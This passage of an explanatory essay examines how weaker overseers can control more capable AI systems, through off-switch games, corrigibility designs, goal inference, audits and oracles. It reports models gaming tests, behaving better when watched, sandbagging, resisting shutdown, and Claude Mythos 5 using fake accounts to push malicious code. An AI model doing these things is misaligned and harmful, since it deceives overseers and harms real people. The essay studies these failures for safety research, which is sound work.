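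Reliability might instead increase along the chain. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a "Basin of Good Deference", in which trusted AI systems are aligned and wise enough to make their successors more so. The post estimates that such systems would have perhaps a more than 90 per cent chance of managing the risks, given about a month's lead over other dangers. But that estimate assumes the first systems are already aligned and wise enough, and the post acknowledges that people couldn't effectively check the systems' work on their successors. It recommends handing over to AI systems only slightly more capable than the job requires, since weaker ones are easier to oversee and less likely to scheme.

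Correlation has the opposite effect when several supervisors check the same step and any one of them can stop it. Suppose two reviewers each miss 24 per cent of failures. If their errors are independent, 5.8 per cent of failures get past both. Shi and colleagues measured an error correlation of 0.60 between two AI models from different companies, and 0.41 between people and a model. At those correlations, about 17 per cent of failures would get past the two models, and about 13 per cent would get past a person and a model.

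Adding more AI judges may achieve little. In *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small language models as judges, the best panel of three was right 89.61 per cent of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges made mostly the same mistakes. Discussion can also spread errors. When Carro and colleagues had three copies of one model deliberate, a judge in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one. Discussion improved panels of seven from 58 to 64 per cent when the judges were different models with different assigned backgrounds, but it didn't improve panels of identical judges.

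A chain with two reviewers at each step gains most when the two make different mistakes. If each reviewer catches 76 per cent of failures, a two-step chain succeeds 89 per cent of the time when the reviewers' errors are independent, but only 69 per cent when the errors within each pair have a correlation of 0.6. Pairing a person with an AI system should help more than pairing two AI systems, provided the person reaches a verdict before seeing the AI's answer.

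## A stronger agent that is unsure what the weaker party wants

A supervisor who finds a flaw in a plan still has to get the agent to stop. In 1951 Alan Turing suggested that people might control intelligent machines by turning off the power at strategic moments. But as the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out, almost any goal gives an agent a reason to prevent this, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. His remedy is to build agents that try to do what people want but are unsure what that is.

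### Two players with one goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, formalized this idea as what researchers now call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the human knows how the reward depends on what happens. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward function and updates these probabilities as it watches the human. It doesn't adopt the human's desires as its own, so if it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn to bring that person coffee.

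The shared goal gives the human a reason to teach. Suppose she values paperclips at 0.49 each and staples at 0.51, and the robot doesn't know this. She makes two items while it watches, and it then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Two staples would be worth 1.02 to her, and one of each only 1.00. But if the robot saw two staples, it would make 90 more, worth 45.9. If it saw one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. So she does better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to show the robot that she wants both.

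Assistance games are hard to solve, but methods have improved. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) describes a later system, AssistanceZero, that helped effectively in the video game Minecraft, where the other player had one of more than 10^400 possible goals.

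### Why an uncertain agent leaves its switch alone

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the model to shutdown. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to a human, but it doesn't know U. It has three choices:

- It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. This is worth E[U], the average of U according to the robot's beliefs.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
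- It can defer, by proposing the action and waiting. A human who never errs allows the action if U is positive and switches the robot off if U is negative. The result is U or 0, whichever is larger, so deferring is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same holds for their averages, so deferring is never worse than acting or shutting down. Deferring is strictly better than both if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

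Suppose the AI system that runs the electricity grid is considering a change to the network. It thinks the change is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Deferring to engineers who never err has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because they allow the change if it is good and block it if it is bad.

The system gains from deferring only because the engineers' decision depends on U. A lightning strike that stopped the change half the time, whether the change was good or bad, would cut the change's expected value from 4 to 2. So the system has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from the engineers.

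### How a growing gap erodes deference

Now suppose the engineers make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the change is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e.

Deferring is worth more than acting, which is worth 4, only if the engineers' error rate, e, is below one third. If the system is 99 per cent sure that the change is good, acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so deferring is better only if the engineers err less than about 2 per cent of the time.

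| System's confidence that the change is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to people who never err | Error rate at which deferring stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.00 | 8.00 | 33% |
| 90% | 7.00 | 9.00 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.70 | 9.90 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A growing capability gap weakens a system's deference to its engineers in two ways. A more capable system learns more about what people want, so it becomes more certain. Its plans also become harder to judge, so the engineers make more mistakes when judging them. Engineers who err 10 per cent of the time would keep their veto over a system that is 90 per cent sure, but lose it over one that is 99 per cent sure.

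The system may not give engineers a veto, even if their judgement is perfect, when waiting for them loses value. If it is 99 per cent confident in the change, review by engineers who never err adds only 0.2 to the change's value, so the system will act alone if waiting would lose more than that. The loss is likely to be greater for a system that thinks much faster than the engineers do.

An agent that is certain of U defers only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't always regard this as a fault. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the child switch it off. If the agent's beliefs are right, ignoring a poor judge is better for everyone, including the judge. But an agent with wrong beliefs will reason the same way.

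People may also err less when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled this by letting the human allow the action with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where e is now the mathematical constant and a larger β means more erratic decisions. At β = 5, the human wrongly blocks an action worth +10 about 12 per cent of the time, but wrongly allows one worth −20 less than 2 per cent of the time. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it does best to defer when

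σ² E[π′(U)] > |μ| Pr(C).

π′(U) measures how strongly the human's decision responds to U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The robot is therefore more likely to defer if it is very uncertain and the human responds strongly to what is at stake. It is less likely to defer if it is confident about the decision and she would often overrule it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that a robot dealing with an imperfectly rational human leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

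Designers could make the agent less certain than its evidence warrants, but that would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty caused a greater loss when the robot had more actions to choose from, as a more capable agent probably would.

### Once the agent has learned all it can

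In the off-switch game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs, and then decide for itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at MIRI consider this a basic flaw in relying on uncertainty and call it the problem of fully updated deference.

Suppose the grid system can study people's records and past decisions and learn whether the change is worth +10 or −20. Disabling the switch and studying first is then worth 8, the same as deferring to perfect engineers and more than deferring to engineers who sometimes make mistakes. A system that expects to learn this in the future also has a reason to avoid shutdown now.

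Designers can't solve this by making the system believe that human behaviour reveals nothing about U. Pressing the switch is also human behaviour, so the system would have no reason to heed it.

Learning also can't recover a goal that the designers left out of the system's starting beliefs, because in Bayesian reasoning a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that people have programmed to follow their preferences, but that decides to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI is unsure about the colour and might ask, but no answer would make it doubt that people want paperclips.

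Defenders of assistance games reply that the problem is the agent's starting beliefs, not its uncertainty. If those beliefs include people's true preferences and the agent learns correctly, it will resist shutdown only when shutdown would be a mistake. That is true, but people want an off switch largely in case the designers made a mistake, which could be in the starting beliefs. A more modest defence is that uncertainty could keep an agent deferential while it still has a lot to learn.

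### One wrong sign

A single programming error can remove the incentive to defer. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes an agent that can take a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and only the human knows which, so the risky option is really worth 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has mistyped the minus as a plus, so the agent believes the risky option is worth 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so nothing the human tells the agent about θ will change its choice.

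The error and θ = 1 occur together 5 per cent of the time. The resulting loss of 50 lowers the average payoff by 2.5, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases. An off switch that the agent can ignore doesn't help, because the faulty agent expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down.

Suppose the designers instead build the agent so that it must shut down on command. The human can then ask for the safe option and shut the agent down if it goes for the risky one. Her payoff is 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the other, so it averages 0.9. But if the faulty agent can reach the risky option by a route where the switch doesn't work, it will do so.

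Rewarding the agent for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even an agent without the error shuts itself down and does no work. A reward that exactly offsets what the agent would lose leaves it indifferent, so a tiny advantage, such as having a use for the switch's parts, might lead it to avoid the switch.

Carey recommends a shutdown module that can override the rest of the system and is small and simple enough for people to verify rigorously. The agent must also have a slight incentive to keep the module, even if the agent's goals are wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't provide one.

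### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an agent may be right not to defer even to a perfectly rational human who shares its goal.

In their example, an AI assistant has some code that will delete files from a user's computer. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

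| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can base her decision only on her version. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0, so she refuses, and 2 on version 2.0, so she agrees. The average over all four cases is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because the user then knows that any code it asks about is modern. The four payoffs become +3, −1, +5 and 0, an average of 1.75.

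If the assistant could tell the user the type of code, she could make every decision correctly, for an average result of 2. Garber and colleagues proved that an agent can always defer without loss if it can pass on everything it has observed. A more limited channel can make the agent defer less, and so can giving the human more information. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user knows only the first digit of her version, the assistant always asks her. When she knows the full version number, it asks about only one of the two types of code. She then has less control, but the average result rises from 1 to 1.33.

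These results are discouraging where the capability gap is large. The theorem about passing on everything is little help if the agent's observations would fill a million pages or rest on concepts that people lack. If the agent already knows everything the human knows, it never needs to defer. Garber and colleagues also considered a human who doesn't ask why the agent is deferring to her. Such a human can make worse decisions when she has more information, so an agent acting in her interests may have a reason to keep her less informed.

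### Ranking deference above the task

Some newer designs make deference a separate goal, so it doesn't depend on the agent's uncertainty. They build on 2015 work by Nate Soares and colleagues, who called an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) restates their criteria: the agent shuts down when asked, doesn't prevent or seek its own shutdown, builds only successors that also obey, and otherwise pursues its task. Nayebi proved that no single reward can guarantee all of these behaviors in every environment where an agent can tamper with its reward and some disasters receive positive reward.

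Nayebi's design therefore gives the agent five separate goals, in order of priority: deferring, keeping the switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. Suppose the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10, and the goals have weights of 43, 23, 22, 21 and 1. The agent scores +1 for deferring and −1 for not deferring, so after weighting, deferring gives it 86 points more than not deferring. Acting alone could gain it at most 85 points from the other goals combined, so the agent always defers, however confident it is.

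Unconditional deference can lead to a worse result when the agent is right. At 99 per cent confidence, deferring to engineers who err 10 per cent of the time is worth 8.9, compared with 9.7 for acting. Deference doesn't guarantee a good result either, since Nayebi proved that an agent can be corrigible and still do harm. The proof that people benefit assumes that they press the switch whenever their information favours shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average. The second assumption could easily be false for a system that runs a country's electricity supply in winter.

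Other recent work disagrees about what corrigibility requires. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that, besides uncertainty, the agent needs some pairs of options that it doesn't rank and some goals that no gain elsewhere can outweigh. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) offers a way to make any goal corrigible, whereas the off-switch result applies only to an agent already trying to serve the human. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, since the agent should perhaps encourage people to stop it if its actions would lead to catastrophe.

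All of these designs require developers to give an agent the goals they intend, and MIRI doubts that present training can do this. Nayebi's guarantee still holds if the learned goals contain small errors, but not if a goal is wrong altogether. Nayebi also proved that if attackers can modify the agent, no general method can determine whether the modified agent will ever disobey, although auditors can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps.

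### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati keep the agent's original training unchanged and add a second layer that learns when to ask for help. At each step, the agent either goes ahead or asks, and the human either trusts it or monitors it. The human can correct the agent or shut it down only if it has asked and she is monitoring it.

Their main theorem is that if the agent gains by going ahead instead of asking, the human can't lose by it. This requires that the agent's gains and losses from changing its behaviour match changes in a quantity that the human shares, and that she gets no separate benefit from hearing more questions. Designers can meet both conditions by giving the agent and the human the same reward, with a large penalty for unsafe actions and small ones for the agent's questions and the human's attention. But when the rewards are identical, the theorem is almost true by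 definition.

The guarantee weakens quickly if the agent has interests of its own. If private interests can change either side's reward by up to κ at each step, and both discount the future by a factor γ, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the maximum loss is 40.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on a simulated robot after new pools of lava had made its usual route dangerous. The penalty for entering lava was 50, so a possible loss of 40 is nearly as bad as entering it once. The simulated human could recognise danger but knew nothing about the robot's destination, and corrected the robot by picking a safe move at random. The pair still learned to reach the goal without touching lava, using oversight on 28 per cent of steps.

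A second test used tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock, with language models playing both the agent and the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of the risky steps and 3.9 per cent of the safe ones. The test shows that two models can learn to coordinate when the training environment already marks which steps are risky. It doesn't show how well real people would do in the human's role, or what would happen at a step whose danger only the agent could recognise. The method is also meant for cooperative agents, because an agent can avoid correction by never asking.

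### Adjusting caution to results

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, drop the assumption that the agent is cooperative. The agent proposes several actions and gives each a score U. A group of weaker overseers also scores each action, along with a cautious default such as doing nothing. The penalty Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for an action and their scores for the default. The system carries out the action with the highest value of

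U − λΔ,

where λ sets the level of caution. If the agent rates an action 0.7 higher than the default and the penalty is 2, the action wins until λ reaches 0.35.

After each step, λ changes by η(ℓ − α), where ℓ is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the rate of harm people will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 5 per cent and η = 0.3, one harmful action raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to cancel one harmful one. Overman and Bayati proved that the average rate of harm comes down to α or less over time, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires a default that does no harm and overseers whose scores always distinguish other actions from that default.

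They tested this on 300 real software problems. For each problem, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a thorough solution, a less thorough one and a minimal one, which served as the default. About half of the thorough solutions contained a security flaw that the researchers had told the agent to plant. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the solutions after seeing only a few files from each project.

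| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with planted flaws | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal one | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough one | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The system stayed close to its targets, but this is weak evidence that the overseers could spot the flaws. After each choice, the system learned whether the solution had a planted flaw, so it could have met any target by choosing the minimal solution often enough. Picking the thorough solution for a random 9 per cent of problems and the minimal one for the rest would also have let through flawed solutions to 5 per cent of problems, and solved about 13.5 per cent. The overseers' scores therefore added only two or three solved problems out of 300. They seem to have helped more in a text-based adventure game, where a target of 15 per cent cut ethical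 violations from 21.5 to 12.7 per cent with no loss of reward.

Overman and Bayati note that their method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, because it limits the average rate of harm and learns from harm that has already happened. A country can't adjust its level of caution after its grid has collapsed for good. The method also depends on people noticing the harm. If they miss half of the harmful actions at random, the system counts the missed ones as harmless, and a target of 5 per cent allows a true rate of 10 per cent.

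## Finding out what the stronger agent wants

Designers who intend to build an agent that serves people can end up with one that has a different goal, as Carey's mistyped sign showed. People then have to work out the agent's real goal, mostly from its behaviour. The engineers could watch an AI system run the electricity grid for years and still not know what it is trying to achieve.

### One set of choices, many goals

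Inverse reinforcement learning is the computer science term for inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores every action in every situation, and looks for the behaviour that earns the most reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions fit an agent that never makes a mistake. There are usually many. For instance, a reward function that scores every action the same fits any behaviour, because anything the agent does is optimal. According to *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021), researchers often use this example to illustrate the problem.

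Watching the agent in more situations can rule out some candidate goals. Suppose the grid system always sends power along the northern line, which is the cheapest and the cleanest. It may be trying to minimize cost or pollution, and the engineers can find out which by watching it on a day when the cheapest line is the dirtiest.

Sometimes a few observations are enough to work out an agent's rewards. Suppose one option gives an agent a reward of x at once, and another gives it y one step later. The agent values the later reward at a fraction γ of its size, and picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(value). If it picks the two equally often when γ is 0.5, then x = 0.5y, so the rewards could be 1 and 2, or 10 and 20. If it also picks the later option 69 per cent of the time when γ is 0.9, then 0.9y − x = 0.8, and the two equations together give x = 1 and y = 2. In *Identifiability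 in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally that, for agents that choose in this slightly random way, observing choices under two values of γ or in sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward function up to a constant.

This calculation works only because the observer knows how the agent turns values into choices. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every such inference needs a model of how values lead to choices, and that the true relationship in humans is practically impossible to capture in full. Nobody has a complete model of this relationship for a large neural network either.

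### When the agent might be making mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer can learn about an agent's preferences without knowing how rational the agent is. They were considering a machine studying people, but the same mathematics applies when people study a machine. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour π, written p(R) = π. The planner includes all of the agent's skill, biases and errors. The observer sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

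Suppose the engineers have seen the grid system make three choices.

| Situation | What the system did | Homes with power | Homes with power under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm | Started a reserve plant | 900,000 | 600,000 |
| Heatwave | Asked factories to use less | 950,000 | 700,000 |
| Broken line | Rerouted the supply | 800,000 | 500,000 |

At least three accounts fit these choices perfectly:

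- The system wants as many homes as possible to have power, and it picks the best option for that goal.
- The system wants as few homes as possible to have power, but it has a systematic fault that makes it pick the worst option for its goal.
- The system wants nothing. It follows a fixed list that pairs each situation with an action.

More observations of the same sort wouldn't help, because each account of what the agent wants can be extended to cover them. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

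The second and third accounts are absurd, and people usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of an account by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any account must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the third contains almost nothing else, so it is about as short as an account can be. The second differs from the first only by two minus signs that cancel out, one in front of the reward and one in the planner, so the two are almost the same length and simplicity can't separate a goal from its opposite.

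They argue that the sensible account of a human being is probably longer than the absurd ones. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's goals and errors would include thousands of details like this. This part of the argument is a conjecture supported by examples. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any account short. For a machine that pursues a simple goal with few errors, the sensible account might be as short as the others, but its length still wouldn't distinguish it from its opposite.

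People can judge one another's goals, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that they can't have learned these assumptions from behaviour alone. The assumptions may work poorly for a mind with a very different history.

Engineers who knew what the system would do in every possible situation would not need to know its goals. But they have seen only some situations. All the accounts fit those, but it matters which one is true because they differ about the rest. The fixed list gives no idea what the system would do during a cyberattack. Under the second account, there will be a blackout if the next version of the system no longer has the systematic fault.

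### How greater capability makes goals harder to see

A more capable agent should make fewer mistakes, so the engineers have better reason to assume it is good at getting what it wants. That assumption rules out the possibility that the system wants blackouts but keeps failing to cause them. Unfortunately, an agent that plans well can also work out what its examiners hope to see.

Suppose one version of the system wants to keep homes powered, and another wants control of the grid for a purpose of its own. Both need the engineers' approval, so both keep the homes powered while the engineers are deciding. Bostrom gave the same reason for not trusting a system's good behaviour while it is weak. (An agent might also hide how capable it is, if appearing weak would get it better terms.)

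A test can distinguish the two versions only if the one that wants control fails to recognise the test or misjudges what the examiners are looking for. Both mistakes become less likely as the gap in capability widens. Whether the system would misuse control of the whole grid is the most important thing to test and also the hardest, because the engineers must either give it that control or build a fake convincing enough to fool an agent that understands grids better than they do.

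### How much a passed test shows

Suppose the engineers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the system has bad goals. A system with good goals always passes their test, and one with bad goals passes with probability q. By Bayes' rule, the chance of bad goals after a pass is

0.1q/(0.1q + 0.9).

If q is 20 per cent, a pass lowers the chance of bad goals from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent. If q is 95 per cent, the chance falls only to about 9.5 per cent, so the engineers have learned almost nothing.

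| Chance that a bad system passes | Chance of bad goals after one pass | Passes needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.2% | 2 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 4 |
| 80% | 8.2% | 11 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 47 |
| 100% | 10% | No number is enough |

Even 47 tests may be too few, because that figure assumes that a bad system has an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each test. But the skill that gets it through one test will probably get it through the next. If 95 in every 100 bad systems can recognise every test of this kind, and the other five fail the first one, the estimate stays at 9.5 per cent however many tests the system passes.

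Failing a test is more informative than passing one. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of having bad goals, and that systems with good goals fail 1 per cent of tests by accident while those with bad goals fail 5 per cent. A single failure raises the chance of bad goals to 36 per cent, while a single pass lowers it only to 9.6 per cent.

If a system can recognise tests, its examiners can't tell whether it is behaving well because it means well or because it is being tested. The ability isn't itself a sign of bad goals, since a well-meaning system may notice a test and carry on as usual.

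### Models that suspect a test

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. It reports that in 96 per cent of the runs of one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

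The 96 per cent figure shows how often the model raised the question, not how often it concluded that it was in a test or acted differently as a result. Anthropic has a measure that comes closer to showing how often a model acts differently. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator examines the model's internal activity in each transcript of an automated audit. A judge model then scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The judge found that this happened in 43 per cent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

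The score doesn't show whether the choice became better or worse. A small experiment on Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, gives a hint. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

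This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The 34 per cent also comes from a staged environment, so it isn't the rate of cheating in ordinary use. A model might take the extra sentence as a hint about what the user wants. But the experiment shows that a good score can be misleading. Across peralice's whole set of staged tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs, a third as often as the next best model. That could be because it was more honest or because it was better at noticing the traps. It did exploit flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task.

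Anthropic says the model's suspicion that it is being tested makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict, as Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The company still rates the risk as low. cheema credits Anthropic with acknowledging that test awareness affects its confidence, but objects that it gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect. Without an estimate, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's tests are closer to the 20 per cent or the 95 per cent row of the table above.

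Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Besides its alignment assessment, it cites experience with earlier models and with training designed to be adversarial, and the particular training given to the models it covers. These additional arguments are useful because they aren't tests that a model can pass or fail. But experience with earlier models presumably includes tests that those models passed, and the report lists as a limitation that awareness of evaluation "may be more prevalent than we believe".

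### Bad behaviour in what may be a simulation

A model that suspects it is being tested also has an excuse for behaving badly. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software that real people maintained. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the model using fake accounts to press a developer who had nothing to do with the test to approve the code.

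An agent might attack people because it doesn't mind harming them, or because it does mind but believes they are simulated. Behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals, so an observer has to infer both. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulation to separate the two explanations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

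This is evidence against an honest mistake, although a model's answer to a direct question may not match what it assumes during a task. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model mentions a simulation in its reasoning. The arithmetic of failed tests supports this recommendation if well-meaning models seldom make the same mistake.

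Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation. In its September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

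### Blind audits of models with planted goals

Auditors can examine a model's training data and internal activity as well as its behaviour. To test whether this works, researchers need a model whose real goal they know, so they plant a goal in a model and ask other people to find it.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second AI system that scores replies. For the 2025 paper *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic first trained a language model on documents describing errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggested that it had acquired a general goal of getting high scores from reward models and not just a set of habits.

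Four teams who knew nothing about the planted goal then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internal workings and training data all found the goal. Their methods included searching the training data, analysing the model's internal activity and trying to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find the goal.

Access seems to have mattered a great deal, but four teams studying one model are too few to establish a success rate. Even if the four attempts were independent, three successes would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 99 per cent. The teams didn't study an ordinary model for comparison, so the exercise doesn't show how often auditors would report a hidden goal where there was none. The planted goal came from documents that spelled it out, and auditors could find those documents. A goal that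 arose by accident during training might leave no such evidence.

A later exercise did include ordinary models, and the auditors did worse. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in certain conditions, and another team couldn't reliably identify which ones. Methods that read the models' internal activity were more promising than conversation but still unreliable. Further training on a single correct example consistently restored the full performance of the underperforming models. It sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been underperforming deliberately.

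An audit's value depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Suppose an audit finds bad goals 75 per cent of the time when they exist, and wrongly reports them in 10 per cent of good systems. If the engineers start from a 10 per cent chance of bad goals, a clean result lowers it to 3 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent for a test that bad systems nearly always pass. An alarm raises it to only 45 per cent, so the engineers would have to decide whether to abandon a system that is still slightly more likely to be good than bad.

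These exercises also have people audit models that other people have altered. A much more capable agent might understand the audit better than the auditors do, and no planted-goal exercise has tested that case.

### Reading goals from internal states

Researchers can use a system's internal activity to distinguish between explanations that fit its behaviour equally well. If the grid system follows a fixed list, it doesn't need to estimate how many homes each option would supply. If it is trying to keep homes powered, researchers may find such an estimate in its calculations and see that changing the estimate changes the system's choice. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes an observer who sees only behaviour.

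Researchers usually begin by comparing a network's activity on examples that contain some idea with its activity on examples that don't. They look for a pattern that separates the two, then check for it in new transcripts. In its summary of tests on Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that its internal activity indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Anthropic also found that the model didn't always say so when it was aware of being tested.

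The first finding makes ignorance a less likely explanation for the destructive actions, but it doesn't show why the model went ahead. The model might be indifferent to the rule, or it might care about the rule but care more about finishing the task. These two explanations would call for different remedies.

Researchers can also suppress the pattern that represents being in a test. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour depended partly on that pattern. Anthropic tried this on earlier models. Mythos Preview behaved slightly worse, and deception increased more in Claude Opus 4.7 than it had in its predecessors. Interventions like this come closest to the estimate that cheema wants for Mythos 5.2, but suppressing one pattern may disturb others, so some of the change in behaviour could be a side effect.

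Finding a pattern for a goal is much harder than finding one for suspicion of a test. Researchers can write examples that obviously look like tests, but they have no collection of models known to have acquired bad goals naturally. If they use models with planted goals instead, they risk building a detector that recognises the planting rather than the goal. The reporter in the diamond vault had a similar weakness. A network may also have no single component that corresponds to a goal, or may represent its goal in concepts that people lack.

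## Restricting what the stronger agent can say and do

If the engineers can't find out the AI system's goals, they can still limit what it can do. A restriction can protect them whatever those goals are, but it usually makes the system less useful to them. For example, cutting a system's connection to the outside world would keep it from sabotaging the electricity grid, but would also keep it from running the grid.

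### An agent that only answers questions

*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines a milder restriction, an oracle, which is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. The engineers would ask it how to route the power and then operate the switches themselves. *Superintelligence 15*, another part of the reading guide to Bostrom's book, points out that narrow superhuman oracles already exist, such as calculators.

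A more general oracle is riskier because people act on its answers. It could give them bad advice or talk them into giving it more freedom. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a worst case in which the oracle can affect the world only through its answers, but at least one possible answer would lead people to release it. The oracle values release above everything else and is clever enough to find that answer, so it will escape if it can say whatever it likes. They propose two designs that are meant to be safe even under these assumptions.

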